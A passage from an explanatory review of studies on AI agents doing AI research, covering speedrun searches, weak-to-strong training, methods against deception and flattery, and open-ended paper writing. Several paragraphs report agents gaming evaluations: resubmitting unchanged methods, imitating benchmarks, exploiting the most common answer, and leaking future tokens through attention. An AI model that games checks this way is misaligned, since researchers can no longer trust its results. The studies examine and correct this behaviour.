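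This comparison was unequal because the human record came from many contributors who had built on one another's work, while Claude Opus generated 800 ideas in one search. The search also optimised a proxy, the loss after 25 minutes of training, whereas the contestants optimised training time directly. Even so, the record-holding human program was more than nine times as fast as the one the search found. Si and colleagues did not test whether the search's ideas would work on larger models or other data.

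They also tried to train a language model to propose better ideas by rewarding it for good experimental results. Its ideas improved on average, but its best ideas did not, because the model learned to repeat ideas that were easy to implement. Versions of two simple changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas in a batch at the start and 119 by the end. A human laboratory that rewarded only reliable small gains might have the same problem.

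More recent agents have done better on the speedrun. In May 2026, the company Prime Intellect reported that its agents had beaten its human baseline after a large automated search over training configurations. This is the company's own result, and its baseline may differ from the record that Si and colleagues used. Ideas that succeed in the contest can have wider uses. The Muon optimiser set one of the early speedrun records, and Moonshot later adapted it for much larger models.

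### Agents with hundreds of chances to improve

Two studies from Anthropic tested training methods rather than architectures or general update rules. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026, set the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

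$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model with correct labels}-\text{weak teacher}}$$

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 70% closes half the gap and has a PGR of 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. They worked a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000.

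The people tuned known methods while the agents could invent new ones, so the two sides had different tasks. The agents could also submit predictions for the test questions as often as they liked and receive a score each time. They did not have the answers, but the scores let them fit their methods to the test, so the questions were not fully held out.

On new data, one of two selected methods worked on both mathematics and programming, and the other worked only on mathematics. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, the gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they had not drawn enough information from the model, so a better implementation might still work.

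Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) included many more people in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed methods, trained a small model and received benchmark scores after each attempt.

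Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, contributed 30 ideas for seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours for each idea but could not revise it after seeing results. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and trained the model with three random seeds. On all seven problems, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. Anthropic puts the human researchers' figure at 20%.

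The lack of revision especially hurt the human researchers' scores because each method was scored by the geometric mean of its improvements on several benchmarks. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. An agent could see this and repair the weak part, but a human researcher could not. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's general abilities.

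The agents also had the advantage of more attempts. Their result was the best of roughly 150 methods, while the researchers supplied about four ideas per problem. If ideas from both sides were equally good and their scores followed a bell curve, the agents would still usually win, because the best of 150 would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four about 1.0.

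Chen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best of many noisy scores biases the agents' result upwards. They see the study as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks, agents generating many candidate methods and people refining the promising ones. They do not treat it as a direct comparison. An earlier version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The current title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

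The agents' low cost is still an important advantage. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each in model fees cost $960, not counting GPUs. One researcher working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour cost $1,200. An organisation that wants a better score on an existing benchmark may reasonably prefer 150 tested ideas to one untested idea, even if the human idea is better than most of the 150.

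The agents' methods also generalized better beyond the search than those in the earlier study. The leading method for each problem outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not used, and the methods selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a lucky score, and others built training data that imitated the benchmark.

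Chen and colleagues also started 30 new agent runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction. The human ideas did not improve the results. But agents in both groups had read the same survey of human research, so the comparison tested only whether a person needed to choose the starting direction.

### Research without an automatic score

In all these studies, agents could measure their progress with a number. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents less clearly defined problems. They took research questions from two unpublished papers, asked agents to write their own papers, and had researchers who had written the originals grade the results. One question was whether a language model's personality could be broken down into separately adjustable traits, and the other was how to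 detect when a model for tabular data had become less accurate on new data. Neither concerned architectures or learning rules.

Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits and GPU time for each question. The agents found relevant literature, repaired faulty GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, but the authors gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

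The agents gave up on good ideas after weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other used small or artificial datasets to rule out six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then argued that the kind of signal it had been looking for did not exist. One reviewer called this a huge leap from a few failed attempts.

Automated reviewers had identified many of the same problems. The agents' own reviewing system never accepted a draft, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both runs ended with more than half of the model credits unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second problem with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software. That agent spent all its credits in just over two days, mostly on small experiments, and its paper had similar weaknesses.

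The human authors also had much more time than the agents, working on their papers for months, and used far more GPU time. They knew that agents had written the papers they were grading, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues note that some of their core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. On the other hand, some researchers on the two Anthropic studies work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and both studies tested Claude. None of this invalidates the results, but it is a reason for other teams to replicate them.

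Two questions are too few to estimate what agents can do in general. The failures are still informative because they occurred when an agent had to decide whether an experiment was adequate or an approach was worth continuing. A search with a fixed score avoids many of these decisions because people made them when designing it.

### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies have published much larger claims about their own research. In *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026), Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

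OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it has built an "automated research intern", a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. In July, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card, OpenAI's safety report on the models, does not mention this contribution.

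These figures are evidence that agents do a lot of work in the laboratories, but they don't measure how much faster research has become. If f is the share of a project's time that agents can save and s is how many times as fast they do that part, the whole project speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

Suppose coding takes 40% of a project's time and agents do 80% of the coding almost instantly. Then f is 0.32, and the project becomes about 1.5 times as fast. The gain is smaller if people have to check the code or if the team is waiting for processors.

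The figures also have no human comparison group and don't measure the quality of the ideas. A person may invent a new architecture and have Claude write all of its code, or an agent may lead a project that produces nothing useful. To measure the agents' contribution, a laboratory could randomly assign similar projects to teams with and without agents, then compare the results, the total cost and the number of abandoned projects.

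### Will search replace hand design?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that use growing compute eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers had tried to program in what people knew, but search or learning at a larger scale worked better. Jeff Clune applied a similar argument to AI research the same year. He proposed automating the design of architectures, learning algorithms and training environments together, because learned solutions had repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones.

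The DiscoRL team concluded that the reinforcement learning algorithms needed for advanced AI may soon come from agents' experience instead of manual design. The progress from LPG to DiscoRL fits this view, since a larger search in harder environments produced a much stronger rule. Testing more designs also gets cheaper as compute prices fall, while researchers' time does not get cheaper in the same way.

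This argument is strongest when the compute needed for each test stays the same. Training an agent on Atari takes about as many steps as it did ten years ago, so a search with 100 times the compute can try about 100 times as many rules. But if training the largest language models also takes 100 times as much compute, the search can run no more full-scale tests than before. It then has to rely on small models, as human teams do, so more compute alone does not guarantee that search will overtake human teams in language model research.

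The other main objection, from Lehman, is that people still choose the problem and the search space. The success of random search in architecture spaces that people designed strengthens this objection, while AgentNAS weakens it because a language model builds the space.

People also still choose what counts as success. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in automated research to move from producing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. This is difficult because agents can find ways to score well without solving the research problem. On a set of mathematics problems, one of their agents could do so after discovering that the most common answer was often correct. In Si and colleagues' experiments, agents repeatedly changed a language model's attention so that information leaked from later words, until the researchers rewrote the evaluation to prevent it.

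Generating training environments automatically, as Clune proposes, would replace some of this work, but someone would still have to decide which environments are useful. Even Gaspard, who generated games at random, screened them with a version of the human-designed DQN.
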